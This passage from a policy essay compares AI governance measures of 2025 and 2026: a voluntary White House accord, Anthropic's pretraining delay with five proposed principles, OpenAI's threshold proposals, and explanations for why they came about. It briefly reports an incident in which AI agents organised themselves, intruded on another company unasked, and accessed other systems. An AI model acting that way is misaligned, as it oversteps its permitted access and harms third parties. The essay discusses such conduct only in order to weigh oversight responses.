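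The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law.

Its content reflects recent failures. The clause about models accessing other systems followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Anthropic alone had reported four cases. It also gives prominence to training and outside evaluation, the areas that OpenAI's May framework covered in least detail. But the tools it uses (internal controls, audits and board oversight) were already familiar from banking, and developers had some of them in place.

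Basu describes the accord as Washington's formal adoption of self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The signatories and their allies disagreed about whether it was enough. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said it proved the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only a start. One would expect Sacks's reaction if a partial measure were crowding out a law, and Amodei's if it were leading to stronger measures.

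The American nuclear industry policed itself after Three Mile Island, but a regulator could still close a plant when peer pressure failed, as it did at Peach Bottom. The accord has no such regulator behind it. AI companies also compete directly with one another, unlike most nuclear operators, so they have more to lose by sharing what they know.

The US government was taking more interest in frontier models before July. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government signed agreements in May to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. In early August, after the incident, the government and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook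 private*, reports that the framework was not public. Secrecy makes such an arrangement a poor basis for further progress, because outsiders cannot see what it leaves undone or press for the next step.

### Anthropic's training delay and the five principles

In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay was in addition to the hold on general releases of new frontier models.

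The direct effect is probably small. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The extra year that Amodei hoped for in September is roughly 150 times as long. A delay at one company has little effect on when rivals reach the same capabilities, and it may not slow all of that company's other research.

Amodei presents Anthropic's actions mainly as a demonstration. They are first steps towards voluntarily following a set of rules that he would like to see in law, for which Amodei proposes five principles:

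- Developers should have to assess the risks of their models.
- Models should undergo testing and auditing.
- Evaluators should be embedded in each company.
- Speed limits should prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors.
- Frontier development as a whole should proceed at a controlled pace.

Some of these principles have much more existing practice behind them than others. SB 53 and the EU rules already require some form of risk assessment, the White House accord endorses outside auditing, and Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. A legislature could build on all of that. Speed limits and pacing have no comparable base of law or measurement. Regulators would have to decide what counts as too much AI involvement in research, or too fast an advance, and then detect it. Existing partial measures have therefore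 made the easier principles easier to adopt, but have done less for speed limits and pacing, which would give alignment research the most time.

Mowshowitz objects that Amodei's "race to the top" aims too low, and he seems right on that point. Companies competing to look responsible only need to outdo one another, and even the most careful could fall far short of what superintelligence would require. Amodei partly concedes this by turning to legislation, since a company would have less reason to ask for laws if it were confident that its example was enough.

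OpenAI moved in a similar direction in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October. The company cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry and asks governments to require developers to secure their systems. It wants governments to adopt widely agreed safeguards and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow, which is very close to the method of the Montreal Protocol.

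OpenAI later proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would be how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass. A shared rule could keep a careful company from falling behind competitors by stopping alone, but its effect on safety depends almost entirely on those missing details.

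### Which explanation fits the record better

| Step | Date | Before or after the July incident | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | Before | The AI Act behind it is |
| SB 53 | September 2025 | Before | Yes |
| New US testing agreements | May 2026 | Before | No law required them |
| Private framework for government review | August 2026 | After | No |
| OpenAI's two pauses | August and September 2026 | After | No |
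| White House accord | September 2026 | After | No |
| Anthropic's training delay | November 2026 | After | No |

The binding rules in this table came before the July incident, and the measures after it were all voluntary. This timing counts somewhat against the view that failures force reform. Fortune reports that some security experts had thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to create enough public pressure for action. More than four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, Amodei was still calling his principles an early outline of possible legislation, and OpenAI was still asking governments to act.

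But four months is too short for most legislatures to pass a law, and SB 53 came a year after the veto of its predecessor. The incident may also have been too mild, since it caused little damage, far below the 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses that OpenAI uses to define severe harm in its legal framework.

The failure seems to have changed what companies were willing to do and discuss. Before July, the rules mostly required developers to describe their safeguards. Afterwards, companies paused training, Anthropic let outsiders in to check its work, and both leading American developers called for some control over the pace of progress. Earlier measures had already given companies ways to respond, including the Critical threshold, METR's investigators and the habit of publishing safety policies, but prominent companies used these much more seriously after a failure became public.

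A third explanation is that advances in the models forced the change. Amodei gave accelerating progress as his first reason for slowing down, and OpenAI acted partly on Astra's test results. Anthropic's November delay fits this explanation better than a reaction to failure, although Amodei had been citing the July incident only two months earlier. More capable models make both accidents and alarming test results more likely, so the record cannot cleanly separate the three causes.

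Not everyone would accept that the incidents call for slower development. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people can keep AI systems under control with methods used in other fields, such as limited permissions, monitoring and fail-safes. On this view, the July incident looks like a serious security failure at a company that ignored warnings, and the remedy is better security rather than slower frontier development. The missed signs and incomplete monitoring support this reading, but it accounts less well for the agents' conduct. Better isolation would have contained the agents, but it wouldn't explain why they organised themselves and attacked another company when nobody had asked them to.

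How much stricter AI rules become after the 2026 measures may depend on whether anyone has to revisit those measures, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol had to revisit theirs. OpenAI has to reassess its legal framework every year, but a company reviewing its own framework has little reason to make it stricter. Companies have agreed to keep meeting under the White House accord, but no outside body can raise the standard if the companies do not raise it themselves.
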